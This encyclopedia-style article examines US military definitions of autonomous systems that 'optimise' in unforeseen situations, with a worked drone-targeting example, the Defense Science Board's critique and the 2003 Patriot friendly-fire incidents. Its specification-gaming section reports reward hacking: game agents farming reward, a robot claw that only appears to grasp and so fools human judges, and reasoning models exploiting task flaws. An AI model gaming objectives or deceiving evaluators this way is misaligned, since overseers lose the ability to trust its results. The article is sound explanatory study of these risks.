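# Military doctrine on autonomous systems that optimise their behaviour in unforeseen situations

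## What it means for a weapon system to find an optimal solution

Autonomous military systems are aircraft, ground vehicles, vessels and weapons that carry out at least part of a mission without a person steering them. Armed forces want them because one operator can supervise several machines, and because they can keep working under water or under enemy jamming, where no operator can reach them. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, a long-range plan for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, says that an autonomous system may also find "the optimal solution" in a situation that nobody foresaw. The meaning of "optimal" matters a great deal when the system carries weapons, because the people who approve, test and launch it have by definition not foreseen the situation in which it will act.

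"Optimal" has a narrower meaning as a technical term than in everyday use. An optimal solution is the option that scores highest under a formula that people wrote, based on whatever information the system has about the world at the time.

### Automatic and autonomous systems

An automatic system follows a preset procedure and corrects small disturbances along the way, as an autopilot does when it holds a heading in gusting wind, but it cannot choose its own path to a goal. With an autonomous system, people set the goal and the system chooses the behaviour that is supposed to reach it. Ballin (2016), in *ARMD Strategic Thrust 6*, a NASA briefing on civil aviation, distinguished automated from autonomous systems by what they do in situations their script does not cover. An automated system, however sophisticated its script, stops and "phones home" for help, while an autonomous system decides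 on the spot what to do. Ballin added that the decision process may be quite simple, although the word "autonomous" tends to suggest otherwise.

*Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (Grabowski and Rajkowski, 2013), written for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, reviews more than a hundred planning documents. One of the fuller definitions it cites, from a 2012 Pentagon research programme, describes autonomous systems as responding to situations that were "not pre-programmed or anticipated", but only "within a bounded domain". For example, a drone built to find routes past air defences may cope with a radar in an unexpected place, but it would not be expected to cope with a ceasefire.

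In practice, the line between automatic and autonomous weapons is blurred. A think-tank commentary, CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, attributes part of the polarised debate about autonomous weapons to people confusing them with automatic ones. Heather Roff, a researcher interviewed for the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, argued that in many instances the difference is unclear. For example, a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles in the order of a preset priority list is automatic. If the gun instead calculates which order gives the ship the best chance of survival, it is autonomous, at least in a limited sense, though the crew might not notice the change.

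Since 2012, US policy has defined an "autonomous weapon system" as a weapon that somebody switches on and that can then choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. This definition does not depend on whether the system optimises its behaviour. A gun with simple preset logic can meet it, while a drone that plans its own route skilfully but leaves the firing to a person does not.

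### Doctrine, directives and law

Doctrine is how armed forces teach their people to fight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Publications* page describes it as what is "taught, believed, and advocated" as right, meaning what works best. Doctrine is official advice, and under the description used since January 2019, the commander's judgment is paramount in all situations.

A directive is closer to an internal ministry order than to a law. Under the *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) of the Department of War (a name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025), a directive establishes policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority. Procedures go into instructions and manuals. The ministry can rewrite or cancel its directives, but it cannot cancel law. For example, a treaty that forbids attacks on civilians binds the state whatever the ministry has written.

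The 2011 roadmap is a plan, so its sentence about optimal solutions imposed no obligations. It is "doctrine" only in the loose sense of a view that an armed force holds and spreads.

### Optimal by what somebody wrote down

The formula at the centre of an optimising system is its objective function, which scores outcomes and which the system tries to make as high as possible. Alongside it stand constraints, conditions that a solution must satisfy whatever its score. A model of the world then supplies the probabilities: if the system does this, how likely is each result? Because results are uncertain, the system compares expected scores, which are averages weighted by probability:

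expected score of an action = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action × score of the outcome)

The system discards every action that breaks a constraint and picks the highest score among the rest.

A mission is a chain of such decisions, each of which changes the options for the next. The standard mathematical treatment is the Markov decision process. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the score earned at each step. A solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy has the highest expected total score over the whole mission, which may mean accepting a poor score now for a better position later. *Sequential Problems*, part of a textbook on decision-making, introduces the method by assuming that the designer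 already has a correct model and that the system can observe everything relevant. It later drops both assumptions, neither of which holds in war.

Take an invented drone with orders to destroy a radar. Its designers wrote this objective function:

score = 100 × chance of destroying the radar − 50 × chance of losing the drone

The planner on board compares three routes.

| Route | Chance of destroying the radar | Chance of losing the drone | Score |
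|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80 − 10 = 70 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 70 − 2.5 = 67.5 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90 − 5 = 85 |

Route C scores much better than the others, so the system picks it. The route also takes the drone over a clinic that is missing from the drone's map, and a missile falling short could hit the building. Nothing has malfunctioned, the arithmetic is right, and C is the optimal solution in the exact sense of the term.

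Adjusting the two weights would not have helped much. If the designers had valued the drone at 70 points instead of 50, B would have scored just above A. But C beats A on both counts, so it scores higher than A with any positive weights, and B overtakes C only if the drone is worth more than 400 points, four times as much as the radar. Neither the formula nor the map includes the clinic, and changing the weights would not add it.

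### When a high score defeats the purpose

The formula in the radar case rewarded something the commander wanted, but some formulas do not. Specification gaming is achieving a high score by satisfying the written objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Most known cases come from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, one of which is close to a military problem. Researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the strategy video game StarCraft II and rewarded them for damage to enemy units and their shields. One of the game's races has shields that grow back. The agents learned to shoot these shields down, wait for them to recover and shoot them down again, because this earned more reward than finishing the enemy off.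 In another case, a boat-racing agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, although it caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that is rewarded for giving users radio coverage, so it hovers near them while its battery drains to a dangerous level.

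Better software may not solve this problem. In a 2022 experiment by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites, more capable agents often reached a higher written score but a lower true score than less capable agents. The problem also continues after training, when language models in use exploit flaws in a task description. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests for this in eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming. Any weapon that took its tasks in words would be vulnerable to the same problem.

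The same process also produces good surprises. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, placed a stone on the fifth line of the board in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, one of the program's creators, recalled that onlookers thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. Dharna and colleagues treat such breakthroughs and the lagoon-circling as products of the same optimisation. An operator who watches a drone take a strange route likewise cannot tell from the strangeness alone whether the software has found an excellent solution or a faulty one. In the Go match, the answer came within hours and without harm to anyone.

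### Three ways of meeting an unforeseen situation

An unforeseen situation is one that the designers did not plan for or include in testing or training data. A system can respond by making a new plan, by applying what it learned earlier, or by learning while operating. One system may do all three in different parts of its software.

Planning afresh means rerunning the calculation with an updated model. For example, a drone that detects a second radar raises its estimate of the danger on one route and compares the routes again. The objective stays the same and only the model's information changes, which makes this the easiest method to follow from outside. Its weakness is that the model may be wrong. The Department of Defense expected a system to build its model by combining data from several sensors, and noted that a camera facing the sun provides nothing usable for identifying an object.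 A planner that doesn't detect the fault will calculate just as precisely from the bad data. Choosing the highest-scoring route even tends to favour errors, because among routes of similar real merit, the one whose score the model overstates most will rank first.

Developers can instead train a policy beforehand, usually in simulation, over a great many practice runs. In flight, the system feeds its sensor readings into the policy and gets an action within a fraction of a second, without comparing alternatives. This speed makes the approach attractive, but the policy may generalise poorly. It produces an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in training, and a bad action may look no different from a good one. Dharna and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to drive in mountains, which could perform arbitrarily poorly on flat ground because the terrain is unfamiliar,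 even though a human driver would find it easier.

The remaining method is for the system to keep learning in the field. The Department of Defense wanted this because programmers cannot anticipate every contingency. It wanted systems to learn fast enough to matter against an adversary and to pass lessons to other machines that had not yet met the problem. Bad lessons would spread the same way. The department also conceded that such flexibility complicates the predictability that commanders need. Grabowski and Rajkowski write that testers cannot verify large parts of the code because it does not exist yet. The system that fights therefore differs from the one that passed the tests. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) finds that checking a system in its real surroundings is a more acute problem for systems "optimized in the wild". It mentions one partial answer, a hybrid that switches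 from learning to a safety controller to prevent disasters. Somebody still has to set the limits for that switch in advance.

People can step outside a problem and consider what the commander intended. The Department of Defense wrote that artificial systems lack this ability, so algorithms that excel at finding optimal solutions to particular problems "may fail, and fail badly" on others.

### What would have kept the drone off route C

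Suppose the designers of the radar drone had prohibited launches from any route where a missile falling short could land within 300 metres of a medical site. If the clinic is on the map, this rule excludes route C, and the system chooses route A, which scores 70 points. If the clinic is missing from the map, route C passes the check and the system chooses it, as before.

A constraint that covered every building, labelled or not, would protect the clinic even though nobody had thought of clinics, as long as the drone's camera could pick out buildings. Somebody would still have had to think of gaps in the map. A constraint this broad might also rule out A and B, leaving the drone with no permitted way to attack the radar.

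A penalty term subtracts points for an outcome rather than forbidding it, so the system can trade that outcome off against other things. Say a strike along C has a 0.3 chance of hitting the clinic, and A and B have none. If the designers set the penalty for a hit at 40 points, C loses 12 points, still scores 73, and still wins. If they set it at 60, C drops to 67 and A wins. The designers have in effect decided how heavily harm to the clinic counts, and with the lower penalty the system will choose C even though its model includes the risk. If the clinic is not on the map, the model puts the chance of hitting it at zero, and C keeps its 85 points however large the penalty is.

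*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests the effect of penalties in a very small simulation. A cleaning robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. Trained on this count alone, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 but delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei then added penalties for each use of the rug and for ending a run while still carrying dirt. The robot again scored 23 and stopped using the rug, but it delivered only two of the four units of dirt.

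It had also picked up a third unit and failed to deliver it, which was one of the two things the penalty was meant to discourage. Osei proved that a hard limit on the number of such events would guarantee a minimum amount of real cleaning in every run, but the experiment did not test this. Both the penalty and the proof depend on a complete list of the ways to cheat, which is not available for a battlefield. Osei could compile one because the experiment's small world has six possible actions and a single fixed layout, and does not claim that the fix works in other layouts.

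The remaining option is to have a person approve every strike. An operator who has heard of the clinic from another source can refuse, but one who sees only the drone's map will see a good route and no clinic. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a robot claw on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it, and the researchers had to add visual depth cues before the judges could tell the difference. Approving every strike also requires a working radio link, and the loss of that link was one of the reasons for wanting autonomy.

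The drone could instead query the operator only in uncertain cases, but it would need a way to detect them. A simple rule would be to send a request whenever the two best scores are within five points of each other. Route C leads by 15 points, so the drone would send no request. Without C, the gap between A and B would be 2.5 points, and the operator would get a question about two routes that are both harmless to the clinic. A more useful rule would be to compare the camera picture with the map and send a request when a building stands where the map shows open ground. The drone would then detect a fault in its own model, which is the kind of uncertainty that matters here. This would require a camera and software good enough to spot the building, and a designer would have to decide beforehand that an unmapped building is reason enough to stop and query the operator.

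## The US definition of 2011 and its origin

The sentence about optimal solutions comes from the 2011 roadmap's nine-page chapter on autonomy (chapter 5), which begins with a definition. In the opening lines, the Department of Defense wrote that it had to prepare to take "maximum practical advantage" of progress in the field. A footnote traces this to a March 2010 memo that set the terms of reference for a study by outside advisers. That study, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), contradicts the roadmap on what happens to optimal solutions in new situations.

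### The definition, clause by clause

The department described an autonomous system as "self-directed toward a goal". It explained that such a system needs no outside control and that "laws and strategies" direct its behaviour. The system therefore chooses its own actions, but within rules that teams of operators and software developers "initially" write and test.

The definition includes the word "initially" because autonomous systems "can develop modified strategies for themselves" through machine learning. "Modified" suggests that the learning starts from a strategy people supplied. The definition doesn't specify when the learning stops, so it is unclear whether it covers the learning in the field that the department asks for later in the chapter.

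The phrase "human-directed goal" requires that a human set the goal, but not that the goal be specific. An order to destroy the radar at a given grid reference is a human-directed goal. So is an order to keep enemy air defences from interfering with a landing, although a commander who gives this order decides much less and leaves the system to work out what to attack.

The department then claims that autonomous systems "may even optimize behavior in a goal-directed manner in unforeseen situations". "May even" makes this a possibility, so a system that copes badly with surprises would still count as autonomous. The department follows this with an explanation in brackets, introduced by "i.e." as if the two statements meant the same thing, but the explanation drops the "may": "in a given situation, the autonomous system finds the optimal solution". It also replaces "unforeseen" with "given",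 which changes the claim a great deal. Any route planner can find the best solution in a given situation once somebody has described the situation to it, but nobody has described an unforeseen situation.

At the end of the description, the department added that an autonomous system makes decisions based on rules or limitations, works out which information matters for a decision, and performs better than a system that operates in a predetermined manner. The second of these abilities is the most ambitious. For that, the radar drone in the previous section would have had to realise that its map might be missing buildings, and that this was worth checking. Two pages later, the department wrote more modestly that rule-based autonomous systems can be highly effective in fairly static surroundings and on undemanding missions, but that most of its own missions are not like that.

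### A footnote from 2004

A footnote at the end of the description cites Annex C, on autonomous operations, of a 2004 study by Study Group 75 of the NATO Industrial Advisory Group. The Pentagon therefore drew on a NATO study, but the footnote has no page number and the description has no quotation marks, so the footnote could cover the whole description, including the phrase about an optimal solution, or only the last sentence. It is also unclear from the footnote whether the NATO group had weapons in mind. If the phrase does come from the annex, it is seven years older than the roadmap and twelve years older than AlphaGo's surprising move.

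The advisory group, or NIAG, carries out "pre-competitive" technical studies at the invitation of the alliance's national armaments directors, to help them develop requirements for equipment. Under its procedures, the directors approve a proposal, a study group does the work, and the sponsors assess the result. This process does not turn a study into NATO doctrine. Companies that hope to sell autonomous machines also have a reason to describe them favourably, but that is not evidence that this annex does so.

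The Pentagon could have used American terminology from the same year. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, edited by Huang (2004), contains the vocabulary of a working group of US federal agencies that was defining levels of autonomy for uncrewed systems. The chapter does not explain why its definition draws on the NATO study instead.

### Manpower, speed and the four levels

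The most pressing reason for autonomy in 2011 was a shortage of people. The US Air Force was working towards 65 round-the-clock combat air patrols by drones, and it calculated that they needed 1,750 pilots, about 27 for each patrol. General Norton Schwartz, its chief of staff, said the trend could not continue indefinitely. People also had to watch the pictures the drones sent back. General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained in November 2010 that analysts stared at "Death TV for hours on end" to find a single target.

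The Department of Defense also wanted faster decisions, and machines that could keep working when they lost contact with their operators. Even when the radio link worked, its bandwidth was limited. Live video takes roughly ten times the bandwidth of the signals that control the aircraft, so a drone that analysed its own video and sent back only the findings would need much less bandwidth.

The chapter gives a table of four levels describing how far a system had moved from human control. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the invented radar drone.

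| Level | Division of work | The radar drone at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human operated | A person makes all decisions. | An operator steers it and fires. |
| 2. Human delegated | The system performs functions that a person switches on and off. | An operator turns on the autopilot for the flight out, then takes over. |
| 3. Human supervised | Both can start actions, but the system only within its current tasks. | It changes its route when it detects a new danger, while an operator supervises. |
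| 4. Fully autonomous | The system turns goals from people into tasks and performs them without human interaction. | It gets the order to destroy the radar and does the rest. |

At level 4 a person could still step in during an emergency or change the goal, though the department expected that this might involve "significant time delays". Such delays could leave a person with no control over a drone that is seconds away from firing.

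For weapons, the definition described an aspiration. It is closest to level 4, and no armed uncrewed system in US service made firing decisions at that level. The department wrote that people made all engagement decisions for these systems, which is level 1. Some defensive systems on crewed ships and at installations had been able to operate at level 3 for decades. People would keep control over the use of force and the choice of individual targets for the foreseeable future.

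The department also wanted a system's level of autonomy to adjust to the operator's workload and perceived intent, an idea known as sliding autonomy. This would help an operator who suddenly has too much to do, but it would also give the drone the most freedom when its operator is least able to check on it.

### The chapter's own warnings

The department warned that autonomy could weaken command over parts of the force. Every operation has rules of engagement and a commander's intent, both of which may change during it, and the department insisted that nobody should sacrifice either for autonomy. It accepted that allowing autonomy in some operations might require constraints in others.

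It also warned that people may stop paying attention to "vital oversight" in matters with potentially lethal consequences. This risk is hard to separate from the main benefit, because the reduced need for supervision that would let the Air Force use fewer pilots also means that each drone will be watched less. A supervisor with several drones may also have lost track of what one is doing by the time it needs help.

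The department described handing decisions to self-learning software outside the context of specific operations as "a matter of high rigor". It wanted planners to examine the question for a particular unit and theatre of war. That rules out certifying a system as trustworthy in general, since it may be trustworthy over open sea but not over a town.

The department used volcanic ash as its example of the unexpected. Nobody can reliably predict at the start of an eruption how to deal with the ash, and the department thought autonomous systems might have difficulty responding and avoiding the affected airspace. Yet two pages earlier it had called the ability to pursue a goal in unpredictable situations the "special feature" of an autonomous system.

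### Whether the warnings fit the definition

Both passages can be true if they are about different kinds of surprise. *Autonomy PSC Roadmap* (2011), a briefing on US military autonomy research, ranks vehicles by how they respond to obstacles. The least capable vehicle crashes into an obstacle on its path. A more capable one notes the obstacle and takes another route. The most capable, when all its paths are blocked, explores uncharted territory and makes a new map. Its designers foresaw that there would be obstacles, but not where they would be.

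Suppose volcanic ash drifts across the radar drone's route C and would stop the engines of six in ten drones before they could fire. The real chance of destroying the radar falls from 0.90 to 0.36, the chance of losing the drone rises from 0.10 to 0.64, and the true score is 36 − 32 = 4. The planning software has no representation of ash, so it still calculates 85 for route C and picks it over route A, which would score 70. A human pilot could also miss the ash, but a pilot who was told about the eruption could rethink the flight.

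On this reading, the definition holds for new arrangements of familiar things, and the warning applies to unfamiliar things. This makes the chapter consistent, but it narrows "unforeseen situations" far more than the wording does. The chapter also gives no method for a system to tell which kind of situation it has met. The warnings describe the machines of 2011 better than the definition does. A few pages later, the department was less confident about optimisation itself. In a passage about managing large sensor networks, it called true optimisation "an elusive goal that is currently unavailable", obtainable only from a computing technology still in its infancy.

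### Checking a system against situations nobody foresaw

Verification checks that a product meets its specifications, and validation checks that it fulfils its purpose. The radar drone on route C would have passed verification and failed validation. For an unforeseen situation, there is no specification to test against.

The Department of Defense expected the growing amount and complexity of software to severely strain existing test methods. Testers were still using industry standards for software on crewed aircraft. The department thought that without new methods, the result could be extreme growth in costs or limits on what it could field. It wanted "red teams", groups that try to make a system fail, to explore the full range of behaviour that might emerge in realistic simulations. This would catch more problems than a fixed list of tests, but a red team, too, can only simulate situations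 it has thought of.

The department conceded that no process can guarantee error-free operation of a complex system, and that a system's precise behaviour in the real world would become harder to predict. It responded with policy guidelines, so that a system in an unanticipated situation "continues to operate appropriately". This leaves the people who write the guidelines, rather than the engineers, to decide what "appropriately" means in a situation that neither group can describe in advance.

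The Defense Science Board found that much of the autonomy technology already in the field had bypassed formal testing because of the demands of the recent wars. Troops often first learned to use the systems in combat, and they used many of them in ways developers had not anticipated. Unforeseen situations can therefore come from users as well as from the enemy or the weather.

### The advisers reject levels

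The board wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy. It thought that military leaders were holding back partly because they imagined computers taking uncontrolled action, and it listed proven functions that the services underused, such as automatic landing and automatic return to base after a lost link. But it defined autonomy differently from the 2011 roadmap, as a capability that lets a particular action be automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. Because this definition applies to individual actions, a machine can be autonomous in navigation but not in firing. The definition also includes automatic actions, which the roadmap had carefully distinguished from autonomous ones.

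The board reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies on levels of autonomy and told the department to abandon the concept, partly because a system can be at several levels at once. For example, a drone may navigate alone while a person controls its camera, and this division of work may change between take-off and attack. The board also objected that levels direct attention to the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. It found that developers had treated higher levels as goals and had built specific functions instead of systems that keep working when something goes wrong.

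Instead of levels, the board proposed that designers ask which people in the chain of command the autonomy serves, how the division of work changes during a mission, and what the system gives up for each improvement. One of the trade-offs it listed is optimality against resilience. More optimal designs give "more precise results for understood situations" but are more brittle. A system tuned to expected scenarios may break down in a new one, or need more people to keep it going.

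The board's argument is close to the reverse of the 2011 sentence, in which optimal behaviour extends to the unforeseen. Evidence from the field supported it. New capabilities had required extra staff and training at a cost the board called unsustainable, although saving manpower was the main argument for autonomy. The board also linked deaths from friendly fire to new kinds of failure in more autonomous systems. Its argument does not prove that every optimising system is brittle. Designers can include unusual conditions in the model and accept a lower score in the usual ones, but they have to know which unusual conditions to include.

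### What survived in 2013 and 2017

The next plan, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014), repeats the optimal-solution sentence almost word for word, a year and a half after the board's criticism. Its section on autonomy omits the four-level table, the NATO footnote and the warning that optimising algorithms may "fail badly". Directly after the optimal-solution sentence, it adds a caution that automation "is only as good as the software writer and developer". The concerns at the end of the section are mostly practical, such as accurate navigation, bandwidth and rules for lost links.

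The same section shows that the technology was far from meeting the definition. An Army research alliance planned an experiment for 2014 in which soldiers chasing a fugitive would tell a robot to cover the back door of a building. The robot would have to understand the order, find a good position, watch and report. Among other obstacles, the alliance noted that people steered nearly all robots by remote control, that the best robots followed simple scripts, and that robots "cannot explain what they are doing - primarily because they don't know".

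Even so, the department expected the human role to shrink. Galdorisi (2021), in a conference briefing, quotes the 2013 vision of "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making" in the uncrewed part of the force. The corresponding statement in the next roadmap concerns speeding up soldiers' decisions and reducing the risk to human life.

The board's version first gained acceptance among researchers. Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) presented the 2012 definition and the three-part framework as the starting point for the Pentagon's autonomy research. In June 2016 the board published a second study, which described autonomous systems as composing and selecting among courses of action. According to Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018), the Department of Defense cited this study in its roadmap for 2017-2042, published in August 2018.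 The roadmap defines autonomy as a system's ability to "independently develop and select among different courses of action" based on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation.

| Part of the definition | 2011 | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "human-directed" | "human-directed" | "goals", with no mention of who sets them |
| What the system chooses | its behaviour | its behaviour | courses of action, which it also develops |
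| Surprises | it may optimise in "unforeseen situations" | same wording | its rules let it "deviate from the baseline" |
| Quality of the result | "the optimal solution" | same wording | no claim |
| Levels | a table of four | mentioned, without a table | a "broad spectrum" |

Dropping "optimal" improved the definition, because a system can develop and select a course of action that turns out to be bad. Dropping "human-directed" is less welcome, although the department insists on ultimate human control elsewhere in the 2017 roadmap. It also acknowledges that AI cannot yet reason coherently about ethics across the range of situations that military forces may meet, which restates the old warning about commander's intent. The roadmap's introduction does use the word "unforeseen", but to describe disruptive technologies that the Pentagon might have to absorb.

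The newer wording spread beyond the Pentagon. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes autonomous systems as formulating several courses of action and selecting one. SKYbrary's *Autonomous Operations Basics* (2025), an aviation safety reference, adds that an autonomous entity must have the authority, as well as the ability, to determine a new course of action. "Optimal" remains in NATO's definition, which, as quoted in CEPA's *The Challenges Posed by 21st Century Warfare and Autonomous Systems*, allows for a course of action that is "optimal but potentially unpredictable".

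The later definitions bind commanders no more than the 2011 one did. *DOD Looks 25 Years Ahead in Unmanned Vehicle Roadmap* (Garamone, 2013) describes the 2013 roadmap as a report to Congress. The Defense Science Board only advises. The Department of Defense called its 2017 roadmap "strategic guidance" and addressed it to budget planners, programme managers and laboratories, among others, to influence what the services invest in. Companies can read such plans to see what the Pentagon may want to buy. Both later roadmaps refer to Directive 3000.09 of November 2012 for the rules on weapons with autonomous functions.

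## The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking it. The Patriot followed preset rules, so it was automatic rather than autonomous, although in one mode it could fire without an operator's approval. Its failures are therefore a useful baseline for judging systems that optimise. It applied fixed rules in conditions that its designers had not allowed for, and the result was what US policy now calls an unintended engagement.

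### Rules for a different war

A Patriot battery's radar detects objects, a computer classifies them, and operators in a control station see them as symbols on a screen. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how a launched missile flies towards a precalculated intercept point, receives corrections by radio and tracks the target with its own radar on the final approach. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

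*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, thought this much automation suited Safeguard because the Army would accept a high risk of error in a nuclear war. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct every step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, the Army trusted the mode far more than Hawley thought it should.

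A Defense Science Board task force (2005) counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened Patriot-protected areas over 30 days in 2003. Patriots engaged all nine, and none did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, friendly aircraft may have come into a Patriot's view millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could produce a disaster.

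The two aircraft lost amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they account for two of the Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 percent. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, reports that the Army called the 18 percent rate unacceptable. That rate is more useful than the per-sortie figure to an operator deciding whether to fire.

### One minute to decide

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March. It had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet when the missile hit. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found.

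The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the jet. The screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to respond and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, killing both men on board.

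Five of the eight contributory factors the board listed concerned the Patriot. The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending to land fitted them. The board thought the Army should have tailored them much more tightly to the missiles Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement did not protect against misclassification, because they let a crew fire in self-defence at anything the computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile.

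IFF failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission, although the ground crew had tested the equipment before engine start and the navigator had checked the switches. The most likely explanation was a type of power failure that the cockpit did not display. An encrypted reply would have prevented the launch. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as another factor, though a transponder without power might not have answered in that mode either.

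The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning only that the battery worked without its usual links. A crew with a wider view of the air traffic would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. The battery's isolation may also explain the missing codes.

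The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, not Iraq's weapons or false alarms. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The remaining factors concerned flight procedures. The people who wrote the return procedures had not considered where the Patriots were positioned, and the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading. An aircrew could follow them only if it knew that its IFF had failed.

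Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different fixes. A working transponder would have saved this Tornado, but tighter criteria might also have saved the next aircraft whose transponder failed.

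### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, the day after a Patriot crew mistook a friendly aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a Patriot radar locked on to a friendly F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt because the radar stood some distance from the main battery, according to an official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

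The F-16 pilot may have mistaken the Patriot for an Iraqi system. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* quotes Coyle, a former Pentagon test chief, who thought that firing was the right decision. Other pilots were also nervous about the Patriots. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, named them as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

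White died on 2 April, when Patriot missiles hit his F/A-18 near Karbala as he flew back to his aircraft carrier. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, a user-submitted entry, gives the time as 00.45 on 3 April in Iraq, when it was still 2 April in Washington.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), in The Washington Post, reports Central Command's account of the launch, one of two. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air defence command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was under attack. Operators at all three places became "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because one mistaken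 report could make the next more believable.

Hawley gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned them to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the Patriot missile's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

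So it is unclear whether anybody meant to fire. The two accounts may be compatible, because somebody summarising the inquiry might have described an order that caused a launch as an order to launch. Central Command did not explain how so many operators mistook a jet for a missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the command also found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but gave no details. If Hawley is right, the precaution taken after the first accident helped cause the second, because it made an order to get ready trigger a launch.

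### Overreliance on automation

People who work with reliable machines tend to accept the machines' output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. The Patriot crews had acquired some of this bias in training. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of the Patriot with the Navy's use of the Aegis air defence system, and concludes that an organisation can build automation bias into its doctrine and training.

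In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then commanding at the Army's air defence centre, asked how a crew can be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are poor at watching a screen on which nothing unusual happens. They lose practice as they do less themselves, and when something goes wrong they must first work out what is happening. He argued that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the rules on human control require. He had described most of these problems in a 1992 working paper. After the war, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq.

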